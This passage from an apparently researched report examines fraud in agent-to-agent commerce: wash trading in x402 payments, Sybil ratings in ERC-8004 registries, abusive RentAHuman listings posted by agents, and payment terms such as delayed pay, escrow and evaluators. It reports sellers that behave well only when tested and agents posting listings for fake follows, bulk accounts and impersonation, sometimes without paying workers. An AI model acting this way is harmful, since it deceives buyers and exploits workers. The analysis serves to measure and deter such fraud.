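With π at 0.28, as on Amazon, this chance is 80 per cent if a tenth of the useless tools lie, 44 per cent if half of them do, and 28 per cent if they all do. A more intelligent reader does no better than 28 per cent if all the descriptions are equally good. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that cost nothing to make and cannot be checked. Tang and colleagues note that standard theory predicts this outcome when every seller wants to be chosen regardless of quality.

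Warnings would not help buyers much in choosing between tools either. In ScamWorld, a warning prompted agents to act on signs they could see, but Tang and colleagues cite research on tool choice in which warnings to the buyer had little effect. They suggest that the store publish its own records of what each tool returns.

The experiment took away most of the ways a buyer learns, so the result doesn't show that buyers are helpless. An agent that kept notes could try each of the ten tools on three questions for 3 cents, at a tenth of a cent per call, and this would quickly expose the contact database. Trial purchases work less well if the seller returns a plausible invented figure instead of a blank, or if it recognises a tester and behaves well until the test is over, as Honey's extension allegedly did with suspected compliance checkers.

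A reported view count is more like a tool's description than a duplicate charge. An agent that has paid a clipper twice can find the second payment in its own records, but it has no data showing that bots inflated a view count. A better model would have the same problem because it would see the same page.

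## What have the first markets in which agents pay shown?

Public blockchains record x402 payments, so anyone can count them. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classified every x402 payment they could identify on Base, a blockchain built by the crypto exchange Coinbase. They found 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. In about 85 per cent of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group. They were checking the evidence of supporters of agent commerce, who cite totals in the tens or hundreds of millions of payments to show that agents already buy from one another.

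Wash trading is trading with oneself to make a business look busier than it is, and x402 makes it very cheap. A firm called a facilitator submits each signed payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The ledger doesn't show who owns a wallet, so a person with two wallets can send the same money back and forth between them while the facilitator pays the fees. He may well have a reason to do so, because public rankings sort x402 services by their number of payments, and promoters of some digital tokens cite the same number.

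Ling and colleagues estimate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. That estimate is based on 39 receipts from one day in June and has a range of $96,000 to $554,000. A larger sample of 612 receipts, spread over the whole period, gives a total of $142,996. This lower figure is probably more accurate, since fees were lower in the busiest months.

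On 1 January 2026, Coinbase's facilitator, the largest, began charging for each payment, and the number of payments per day fell by about 684,000. Much of the traffic seems to have existed only while it was free, but some of the largest groups of wallets were also winding down that month, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

### Why most tests for fake activity fail

Investigators look for fake trading on crypto exchanges by checking for signs of a program, such as payments made at all hours, at even intervals or in identical amounts. An honest AI agent produces the same signs, because it is a program that may run on a schedule and pays a fixed price, such as a tenth of a cent, each time it calls the same service.

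Another common clue is that many wallets got their first money from one account. That doesn't prove much here either, because firms that manage wallets for their customers' agents often fund them all from a central account. Tests for strange prices are also of little use, because a web request has no market price to compare the payment with.

Ling and colleagues ask whether the money reaches anyone the payer doesn't control, a test they call value closure. Suppose a firm puts $10 into each of 100 wallets, and all of them buy weather data from one seller. If the seller spends the $1,000 on servers and wages, the purchases may be real. An honest seller has no reason to send the money back to the firm that funds its customers. If this seller does, and the firm refills the wallets each time, ten rounds produce $10,000 in recorded sales from the same $1,000.

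The largest group in the census, lnpay, worked much like this. One account gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and they made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and returned $408,848 of it to the original account. These payments made up 23 per cent of all x402 payments on Base, at a net cost to the owner of $6,917.

Timing was of some use. Among wallets with at least 50 payments, those that paid advertised services were much busier at some hours than at others, as they would be if their users slept at night. Wallets in the linked groups paid at nearly the same rate around the clock. An honest agent on a fixed schedule would also pay at a steady rate, so the census doesn't classify payments by their timing.

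### Three tiers of payment

To apply the closure test, Ling and colleagues first had to decide which wallets belonged together. They linked wallets if the same account had funded them and almost no others, or if their addresses ended in the same improbable string of characters. They didn't count a shared exchange or other widely used account as a link, because such accounts serve thousands of unrelated people. They then sorted the payments into three tiers.

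| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds.

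The evidence is weaker for internal payments. A platform that holds money for many customers might move it among its own wallets each time a customer buys something, so the transfers could reflect real demand. Ling and colleagues compare them to entries in a payment processor's own books, which nobody counts as sales to separate merchants. They make no claim about the owners' intentions. If every internal group identified by only one piece of evidence is really a set of independent parties, the fictitious and internal tiers together fall from 85 to 72 per cent of payments.

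Genuine demand could therefore be as high as $20.3 million excluding only the fictitious tier, or $12.8 million excluding the internal tier as well. Of that $12.8 million, only $187,861 demonstrably went to a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, and Ling and colleagues use this as their lower bound. The rest went to addresses they couldn't name, some of which may belong to legitimate private services.

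Even $187,861 is not a strict minimum, because a buyer and seller with no visible link may still be connected. An operator could send the money to an exchange, withdraw it to fresh wallets and start again, and the trail would end at the exchange. The three self-paying wallets got their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate, and the study caught them only because they paid themselves. If they had paid one another's fresh wallets instead, the study might have placed them in the unattributed tier.

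Ling and colleagues tried to estimate how much of that tier was fake. Seven people judged 500 sampled wallets by their behaviour and reached a clear verdict on 438, which the researchers used to train three statistical models. The models classed 88 per cent of the unattributed payers as behaving like fakes. But the human judges had the same trouble telling an honest agent from a script, so this result is only a rough guide.

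Supply was thin too. The catalogue's 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base led to only 811 different recipients. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, typically less than $4 in total, and 249 had earned at least $10. Two recipients accounted for 77 per cent of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. An agent would therefore be as wrong to judge how busy the market was by the number of listings as by the number of payments.

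### Why other counts differ

The data firm Artemis has published the most widely quoted estimates of fake x402 activity. Its filter, developed by the analyst Lucas Shin, flags wallets that pay themselves or pass money around in circles. Artemis keeps the exact rules secret so that fakers can't adapt to them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

Its estimates vary with the period. Shin estimated that 48 per cent of payments and 81 per cent of their value were fake in December 2025, according to an article republished by the exchange MEXC. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon Real or Gamed* reports that an average of 64 per cent of payments were fake between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, with a peak of 90 per cent on one day. Tessa Vaughn, writing for Forkast, reports about 50 per cent.

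Artemis's totals fell sharply in early 2026. Hoang (2026) reported in February that the number of payments had dropped by more than 92 per cent. A month later, *Coinbase-backed AI payments protocol wants to fix micropayment* (Reynolds, 2026) put the volume at about $28,000 a day, much of it from tests and fake trades. In May, CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reported that volume was 77 per cent below its peak, although the number of payments had recovered to 2.89 million a month. These figures don't show whether the fake share of recorded activity fell.

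A recovery can also mislead. Finbold's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months* (2026), again using Artemis's data, described 672,800 payments on Base on 10 June as a surge. Ling and colleagues found that a jump of about 395,000 payments a day, starting on 9 June, came from one wallet paying one other wallet.

The table compares the census with three later or broader counts.

| Source | Period and coverage | Recorded value | What remains after filtering |
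|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base | $44.1 million | $0.2 million to $20.3 million |
| Visa, with Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026, several blockchains | Not comparable | $15.0 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026, five blockchains | $2.59 billion | $317 million without one contract |

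Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* reports that Artemis counted $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments after removing known wash trades and tests. This payment count is more than five times the 20.5 million in the census's unattributed tier. Some of the difference must come from the additional blockchains. The rest is probably payments that Ling and colleagues class as internal but Artemis's filter lets through. Visa paid for the research and is building payment services for agents, so it has an interest in the size of this market.

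In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) used simpler filters for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. lnpay's address had 337 buyers, so the last two filters would apparently have let it through. A seller could get past the ten-buyer filter by creating ten wallets, which takes a few minutes.

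Hodge then used two tests to estimate how much of the remaining $25.6 million came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. The looser test counted wallets that made small payments of varying size. The stricter test also required them to do so for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to pay more than one seller. The agents' share was 7.5 per cent (about $1.9 million) under the looser test and 0.6 per cent (about $150,000) under the stricter one. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that always bought the same thing at the same price would fail both tests, so the true share could be higher.

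Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) has the largest total because it counts every payment in the digital dollar USDC that uses the same kind of signature as x402, whichever firm submitted it. Almost nine tenths of that money went through one contract that moves funds between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Ling and colleagues' total would have been $772 million instead of $44.1 million if they had not limited their count to a list of known facilitators.

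Published figures for agent payments in a single month can differ widely. Noah Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from the data firm Allium, and $1.6 million after filtering by Artemis.

Some of the trade looks real. Levine describes agents paying a cent for a web-scraping query, and sales teams whose agents buy contact details. Bitquery found about 1,300 sellers on Base that received at least ten payments in July 2026. Roughly three quarters of them were still trading in August, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the 79,301 smaller sellers. Repeat business is a better sign of real trade than high volume, though a fraudster can also keep a fake seller active for two months.

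Other traffic is hard to classify. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that had made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. The varied prices would suit a metered service. The receiving address had sent out only six transactions, so the money hadn't gone back to the payer or on to anyone else. Someone who owns both addresses can pass the closure test by leaving the money there for now, unless the funding of the wallets reveals the common owner.

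### What an agent's reputation costs

An agent that can't judge a seller by its payment count might look at its reviews. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which AI agents can list themselves and receive ratings. It started on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to BNB Smart Chain and Base. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working registry for these checks as of 13 May.

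By then the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that named any service.

Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators, and an owner can get around that rule by opening another wallet. Raters don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came with no proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses.

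The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the standard sets almost no limit on a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single extra rating moves the average to any target τ if its value is

(n + 1)τ − n·m

If an agent has nine ratings that average 60, one rating of 360 raises the average to 90. A large negative rating can likewise wreck a competitor's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

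A buyer could ignore anything above 100. An attacker who wants an average of τ then needs

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. With the same nine ratings, that is 9 × 30 / 10, or 27. Most agents have so few ratings that the typical one needs just one more to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost at 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base, which is the network fee for one rating.

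There isn't much money to steal yet. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents through x402 and the average was $16.74. But 70 cents is still 259 times the cost of the rating, and a buyer with more to spend would see the same scores.

The numbers may not be ratings, because the standard lets people record response times, revenue in dollars or yes-or-no answers in the same field. On Base, 730 entries were revenue figures, most between about $1,000 and $2,300. An agent that averaged every entry would treat a seller's reported income as an extremely good review. Sorting by label helps only a little, because some people who use the label "review" score out of 5 and others out of 100.

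Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party controls but presents as independent. They traced the first money in each reviewer's wallet to its source and flagged reviewers who shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
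| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row shows the results after they removed the flagged reviewers' ratings. On Base, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents had nothing left to calculate a score from.

Ling and colleagues consider a shared source of money insufficient evidence by itself. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain, as common sources. But exchanges often pay customers from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who withdrew from the same account could look like one person. The behaviour of the largest flagged groups does support the finding, because their members worked through long lists of agents and gave similar scores with the same labels.

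Coordinated reviewers are not necessarily promoting anyone, though. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. A firm that ran an automated rating service from several wallets might produce the same pattern without meaning to deceive anyone, but buyers could still mistake its ratings for the views of many separate customers.

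### What agents ask people to do

Buyers did some of the faking on RentAHuman, where agents have been able to hire people since February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 public task listings on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). The median pay was $25 per worker. Some listings were for one worker, but others had places for hundreds.

Software had posted 99 of the listings through two connections meant for programs, and the other 204 came through the website. These counts don't show how many tasks AI agents chose, because a person can write a script and a bot can operate the website. But some accounts posted faster than a person plausibly would, including one that put up 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

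The tasks posted through software varied widely. One account requested a delivery to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, apparently running inside a programmer's code editor, posted pieces of software work. A third wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

Mehta and Deshkumar's six categories of abuse contain 35 listings, about 12 per cent of the total:

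- 12 for gathering or checking information about places and people
- 8 for opening accounts in bulk, for example with Gmail
- 5 for follows and comments on social media
- 5 for signing up to financial services through referral links
- 4 for posing as someone else at work, including in job interviews
- 1 for help with one-time passcodes

Elsewhere, Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive listings, or 17 per cent, without explaining the difference. Some of the 35 are also debatable. Seven of the information-gathering tasks asked workers to phone a public library and report the answers to a program. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that someone could scout a target this way, but an honest agent checking a fact would post much the same task.

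The ten listings for social media activity and referral sign-ups are the closest to ad fraud, because they bought the events that other people count and pay for. At least eight of the ten came through the software connections. One campaign offered $1 each for up to 500 follows. Like farms charged De Cristofaro and colleagues as little as 1.5 cents per like, but the follows in this campaign would come from real people's accounts, and platforms have much more trouble identifying such follows as fake.

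The buyer might not even pay. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed the Instagram page as asked and sent a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid, so the page gained a free follower. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no record of a hired worker. But a buyer might also close a listing after changing its mind, and one unpaid application can't show how often workers lose out.

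### What workers have to prove

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examines what evidence public bounty listings required from workers on 31 May 2026. The study covers 779 tasks, at least 778 of them from RentAHuman. Two people coded every listing separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

Written confirmation was the most common requirement, found in 58 per cent of listings, and 37 per cent required photographs. Other requirements intruded more on the worker's private life. Thirty-one per cent of listings required proof of identity, 27 per cent video, and 24 per cent the use of a personal account on another service. Sixteen per cent required a public post, and 10 per cent financial evidence such as a receipt or an account balance. In 19 per cent, the worker had to be available or provide evidence more than once.

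The worker can't learn any of this from the listed price. Two tasks might each pay $25, one for a photograph of a shop window and the other for the same photograph plus a video of the worker's face. The second buyer gets a little more assurance, but the worker has given a stranger a video they can't take back. Proof of identity also shows only who the worker is, so the agent still needs to check whether they did the job.

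YeckehZaare combined the requirements into a score from 0 to 5. A request for a photograph alone scores 2, or 3 if the worker has to go somewhere to take it. A request for proof of identity scores at least 4. Fifty-six per cent of the listings scored 4 or 5. YeckehZaare chose the weights without asking workers how they felt about each demand, so the score measures what buyers request, not the harm it does. The study also couldn't always distinguish proof of the job from the job itself, since a public post may be what the buyer is paying for.

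The site labels some buyers as agents or bots, which allows a rough comparison with those it labels as human.

| Requirement | Agent or bot label (72 listings) | Human label (676 listings) |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photograph | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Financial evidence | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| Proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Score of 4 or 5 | 58.3% | 55.9% |

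Listings with the agent or bot label required more physical work, more photographs and more repeated checks than those in the human group, but the two groups' overall scores were about the same. The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, so a few busy accounts could have produced most of these differences. When YeckehZaare removed the name with the most agent-labelled listings, the share of the remaining ones that required repeated checks fell to 8.3 per cent, below the human group's 16.6 per cent.

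The labels are doubtful. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site labeled the buyer human in 300 of 303 listings, including all 99 posted through software. If the labels were still that unreliable in May, many of the 676 "human" listings may have come from agents, and the comparison would understate any real difference.

Neither study followed workers through to payment. Of the 779 listings in May, 404 were already cancelled, and the public pages don't show how many people had sent in their photographs or identity documents by then.

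## Can payment terms make faking unprofitable?

A buyer that can't recognise fakes can still make faking less attractive by paying less for each counted event, paying later, paying only for sales, or having a third party hold the money until the work passes a check. But these terms also leave honest sellers worse off or give the buyer a way to cheat.

### Paying less for what is counted

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that tying pay strongly to one activity draws effort away from other work that the employer wants but can't measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get less teaching of what the tests leave out. If the neglected work matters enough, the employer does better with a flat wage.

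Suppose an AI agent hires someone to record prices in shops. A careful worker records 50 an hour, and one who never double-checks records 80. At 40 cents per price, the careful worker earns $20 an hour and the careless one $32. If the agent pays $15 an hour plus 10 cents per price, the careful worker still earns $20, but the careless one earns $23. Someone who stays home and invents 600 prices an hour would earn $75 instead of $240.

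The drawback of the flat part is that a worker who records nothing still collects $15 an hour. Merchants put affiliates on pure commission to avoid paying strangers for nothing. Weak incentives therefore suit sellers the buyer already knows or can watch.

### Paying later

In 2008, a merchant that caught an affiliate cheating usually expelled it and withheld the current month's commission, but wrote off what it had already paid. Edelman, in *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud*, pointed out that a cheat therefore had nothing to lose by trying. He proposed paying all affiliates later, so that merchants would have more time to catch cheats and more money to withhold from them.

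Suppose a seller's fakes earn $1,000 a month and cost $600 to make. Each month the merchant's checks have a 20 per cent chance of catching the seller, who then forfeits everything still unpaid.

| Payment delay | Chance of staying undetected | Expected pay | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1,000 | $400 |
| 1 month | 80% | $800 | $200 |
| 2 months | 64% | $640 | $40 |
| 3 months | 51.2% | $512 | −$88 |

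With a three-month delay, the seller loses an average of $88 on each month's fakes. Opening a new account doesn't help, because it also has to last three months before it receives anything. Edelman's slides *Affiliate Marketing Abuses* (2012) list cheats who come back under new names among the main problems a merchant has to solve.

A delay of n months deters faking if

(1 − d)ⁿ < c/p

where d is the monthly chance of detection, c is what a month's fakes cost and p is what they earn. If the fakes cost $50 instead of $600, the merchant would have to wait 14 months. If they cost $600 but the checks catch only 5 per cent of cheats a month, it would have to wait ten. Edelman concedes that cheats with very high profit margins are hard to deter this way, and cookie stuffers and botnet operators have such margins.

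The later months may also add less than the table implies. In Edelman's illustration, a merchant catches half of its cheats within one month and 80 per cent within three. If it had a 50 per cent chance of catching each remaining cheat every month, it would catch 87.5 per cent in three months. Cheats who survive the first month are probably better at hiding, and those who are never caught still get paid, but later.

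Honest sellers also have to wait. A seller who borrows at 1.5 per cent a month to cover the gap needs $1,046 after three months to be as well off as with $1,000 today. If the merchant pays the extra $46 but saves 0.5 per cent a month in interest by holding the money, the delay costs it a net $31 for each honest seller. With 100 honest sellers, the delay saves the merchant money overall if it drives out at least four cheats who would each have collected $1,000 a month. The extra payment also raises the cheats' expected pay, but only from $512 to $535, which is still less than their costs.

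A long delay also makes mistakes more expensive. If the checks wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest sellers each month, honest sellers as a group lose about 3 per cent of their pay under a three-month delay, instead of 1 per cent under a one-month delay. In *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, Chen, Kumar and Ray (2026) find in a theoretical model that an ad network that tightens its checks may sometimes need to pay publishers more, because false alarms may otherwise drive honest publishers away. In the same model, a network with fewer bad publishers may relax its checks, and the remaining bad publishers may then cheat much more, as Chen explains in George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026).

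Edelman (2009), in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, estimates that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71 per cent of fraud, without reducing its profit, by paying affiliates later. The estimate comes from a model, not a trial. Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud* reports that the delays would have been two to four months and that the network had 4,357 affiliates in 2007.

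Payment terms in 2008 often made fraud harder to deter. Amazon paid about 60 days after the end of the month, but the network LinkShare paid every week. Two other networks paid weekly only to high earners: Clickbooth to affiliates who earned more than $5,000 a week, and CPA Empire to those who earned more than $1,000. Edelman thought merchants could pay trusted affiliates sooner, but high earnings are a poor reason for trust, since eBay's two best-paid affiliates turned out to be cheating. Google's AdSense programme for websites could withhold money only from the start of an investigation, so cheats kept what they had earned before then.

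Lenders can weaken the deterrent further. AdExchanger's *Digital Media Creditor FastPay Says Slow Payments Are the New Normal* describes a firm that advances money to ad networks so that they can pay publishers before the advertisers have paid. This helps honest publishers with their costs, but a cheat can also receive the money before the checks are finished, leaving the lender or the network to recover it.

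### When the buyer reports the result

Under per-action pricing, the ad seller usually has to trust the advertiser to report actions honestly. Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra (2008), in *Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising*, explain that both sides can see a click, but only the advertiser sees what the visitor does afterwards. A shop that owes $8 per sale and reports only 800 of its 1,000 sales underpays by $1,600.

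In its 2007 trial of per-action pricing, Google required advertisers to track sales with Google's software. Nazerzadeh and colleagues thought even moderately sophisticated advertisers could manipulate such software if the profit was large enough. Honest advertisers also had a reason to dislike it, because a search engine could use the sales data to design auctions that take as much of each advertiser's earnings as possible.

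Nazerzadeh and colleagues propose an auction that makes under-reporting nearly pointless for an advertiser that stays long enough:

1. Now and then, the platform gives the ad slot to a random advertiser for free, to keep learning what each one gains from it.
2. Otherwise, it gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest estimated value, based on past reports.
3. The winner reports what the slot turned out to be worth.
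4. The platform charges roughly the runner-up's estimated value, and corrects earlier charges as its estimates improve.

If the winner's estimated value is 10 cents and the runner-up's is 6, the winner owes 6 cents. If later reports lower the runner-up's estimate to 5 cents, the platform takes a cent off the winner's next bill. The price depends mostly on what other advertisers report, so an advertiser saves little by hiding sales, and it risks losing the slot because hiding them lowers its own estimate. The proof shows that the gain from lying eventually becomes negligible compared with the profit from honesty, if the other advertisers are honest and the platform learns quickly enough. An agent that buys from a seller only ten times would never reach that point.

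Paying for several kinds of result gives advertisers another way to game the terms. *Skewed Bidding in Pay Per Action Auctions for Online Advertising* (Agarwal, Athey and Yang, 2009) studies auctions in which advertisers bid a separate price for each action. Suppose the platform expects every thousand impressions to lead to the sale of two tents and two stoves. An honest shop bids $10 for each sale, so the platform expects to earn $40. A rival that has run out of tents bids $25 per tent and $1 per stove, so the platform expects to earn $52. The rival wins the slot and, if advertisers pay what they bid, owes $2 for the two stoves it sells.

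An advertiser can create the shortage deliberately by removing a link or not reporting one kind of sale. It can also alternate, reporting only tent sales in one period and only stove sales in the next, while always bidding high on whichever it is about to stop reporting. Agarwal and colleagues show that this defeats even the fraud-resistant averaging that Immorlica and colleagues developed for clicks. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, requiring advertisers to report a minimum rate of each action means the right advertiser wins the slot again, but every advertiser still has to misreport to win. They expected platforms to allow only one action.

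Per-action pricing may also attract the wrong advertisers. *CPC/CPA Hybrid Bidding in a Second Price Auction* (Edelman and Lee, 2008) presents a model in which advertisers with the most productive websites prefer to pay per click, while those with worse websites prefer to pay per sale. A publisher that accepts payment per sale could therefore show ads for shops where few visitors buy.

Most large platforms now use a compromise. According to *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (2024), advertisers on Google, Meta, TikTok and Taobao mostly bid for the sales or other actions they want but still pay when someone sees or clicks the ad. The platform no longer depends on the advertiser's report to get paid, but the advertiser is again exposed to fake clicks.

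AI agents that pay people on completion are in the advertiser's position, because they decide whether the result counts. The researcher who followed an Instagram page for a RentAHuman task was not paid and had no way to make the buyer admit that the work was done.

### Who pays for the fakes?

If buyers know how many clicks are fake, they can bid less. *Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) analyses a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. In its model, if x per cent of clicks are fake and everybody knows it, advertisers lower their bids by x per cent, and neither the auction's result nor the search engine's revenue changes.

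Suppose the runner-up values a real click at $1 and a fifth of all clicks are fake, so it bids 80 cents. For every 100 real clicks, the winner pays 80 cents each for 125 clicks. That comes to $100, the same as it would have paid without fraud. The loss falls on honest websites. If advertisers bid the same amount everywhere, a website that supplies 100 real clicks receives a share of $80 instead of a share of $100, and the difference goes to the websites that supplied the fakes.

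In 2006, Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, called this kind of adjustment a "perfect economic solution". The same year, Google paid $90 million to settle a lawsuit over click fraud. The adjustment works neatly only if advertisers know the rate of fraud. When they don't, Wilbur and Zhu find that the search engine's revenue can rise or fall. In a competitive auction, advertisers protect themselves by limiting their budgets, so the search engine loses revenue. Where competition is weak, the winning advertiser may find the ads worth buying despite the fake clicks, and the search engine keeps the extra money. Wilbur and Zhu conclude that the industry would benefit from a neutral auditor.

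*Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (Mungamuru and Weis, 2008) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from another model, in which ad networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Neither model establishes how real networks behave. For a buyer, the more practical difficulty is learning the rate. An advertiser that buys thousands of clicks a week can estimate it from its sales, but an agent that buys from a seller once has no past purchases to estimate it from.

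### Holding the money until someone checks

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until agreed conditions are met. This protects the seller from a buyer who refuses to pay for finished work, and the buyer from a seller who takes the money and disappears. Requiring a deposit from the seller adds a penalty, because a seller who cheats then loses the deposit as well as the fee.

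One such system, the Agent Commerce Protocol from the crypto company Virtuals, is already running. Two agents sign an agreement, the buyer's payment goes into escrow, and a third agent, called an evaluator, decides whether the work meets the terms. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, that would make the same roles available elsewhere. The standard's designers were responding to more than $3 million in payments between agents on Virtuals' platform made without escrow or verification, though nobody has audited that figure.

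*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds insurance. Its Agentic Risk Standard, published in April, applies this to jobs in which the seller has to handle the client's own money. In the paper's example, a client wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars and agrees to pay a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. An underwriter offers to insure the $10 for a premium of 20 cents if the seller puts down a $1 deposit. If the exchange fails in a way that the policy covers, the seller can lose the deposit and the underwriter reimburses the client up to an agreed limit.

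They tested the insurance part in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, of which an average of 15 per cent would fail. When the underwriter charged only enough to cover its expected losses, users bought cover for 45 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. When it doubled the premium, users bought cover for 13 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 per cent. The users' losses don't include what they spent on premiums.

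The simulation also shows that popular insurance may be badly priced. An underwriter that never recognised a risky job attracted users in 82 per cent of cases because its cover looked cheap, and it lost $67,483. Hua and colleagues consider measuring risk harder than moving the money.

None of this tested faking, because jobs in the simulation failed at random and everyone learned the true outcome afterwards. A seller of fake views chooses to cheat and hides the result. The insurance would help the seller's victims only if someone established that the views were fake.

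To supply that evidence, *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes that escrow release the money only when the seller submits a "proof of task execution", a bundle of records showing which programs and websites the seller's agent used. The amount of checking depends on the price. Payments under $10 need little more than a receipt, those from $10 to $1,000 need the full proof, and larger ones need several witnesses and may include a period for objections.

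Goenka and colleagues assessed the design by working through two example uses, a shopping agent and a portfolio manager, and four possible attacks, such as claiming a deposit that was never made. They report no measurements of how often it stops a dishonest seller. A proof that an agent fetched a page showing 200,000 views would not show who watched the video. The researchers acknowledge that poor work can pass a simple pass-or-fail proof, and they plan to add checks on quality.

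Escrow and insurance both need someone to decide whether the seller did the job. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) call this decision "clearing" and argue that payment systems for agents take it for granted. Under their protocol, the buyer and seller first agree what counts as success and how strong the evidence must be. Several verifiers, which can be programs, language models or people, then each give a verdict and state the evidence for it. The protocol gives more weight to verdicts based on stronger evidence, and the result stays provisional until the appeal period ends.

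RAILS is a specification whose main guarantee is that no significant payment is made on evidence weaker than the contract requires. Anyone can check whether the rules satisfy that guarantee, but the check doesn't show whether the verdicts are right. If a contract accepted a platform's view count as strong evidence, RAILS would approve payment for an inflated count.

### Four ways to corrupt an evaluator

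The simplest way for a dishonest seller to win over the evaluator is to bribe it. Suppose a job pays $100, and an evaluator that approves fake work has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and losing a $500 deposit. Approving fake work then costs the evaluator $50 on average, so a $60 bribe leaves both it and the seller better off. The deposit would have to be more than $1,000 to deter every bribe the seller could afford, and larger still if the evaluator could take several bribes before being caught. Few evaluators would lock up $1,000 to earn a couple of dollars per job.

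A seller can also set up its own evaluators under different names. Choosing a panel of evaluators at random helps if most of the pool is independent. If the seller controls 30 per cent of the pool, it has a 30 per cent chance of controlling a single evaluator, a 22 per cent chance of controlling a majority of three, and a 10 per cent chance of controlling a majority of nine. But nine evaluators cost nine times as much as one, and if the seller controls more than half the pool, a larger panel makes it more likely to control the majority. Deposits make extra identities expensive, but a rich seller can afford more of them than an honest newcomer can.

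Independent evaluators may collude, such as by agreeing to approve one another's clients. Even without colluding, if a system pays evaluators for agreeing with the majority and most sellers are honest, each evaluator can save effort by approving everything. To catch this, the buyer could secretly include jobs whose correct result it already knows, as long as the evaluators can't recognise them. Some protocols that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe let outsiders put down money to challenge a verdict and collect a reward if they are right. That works only if challengers can find out the truth, and outsiders can't see which accounts watched a video.

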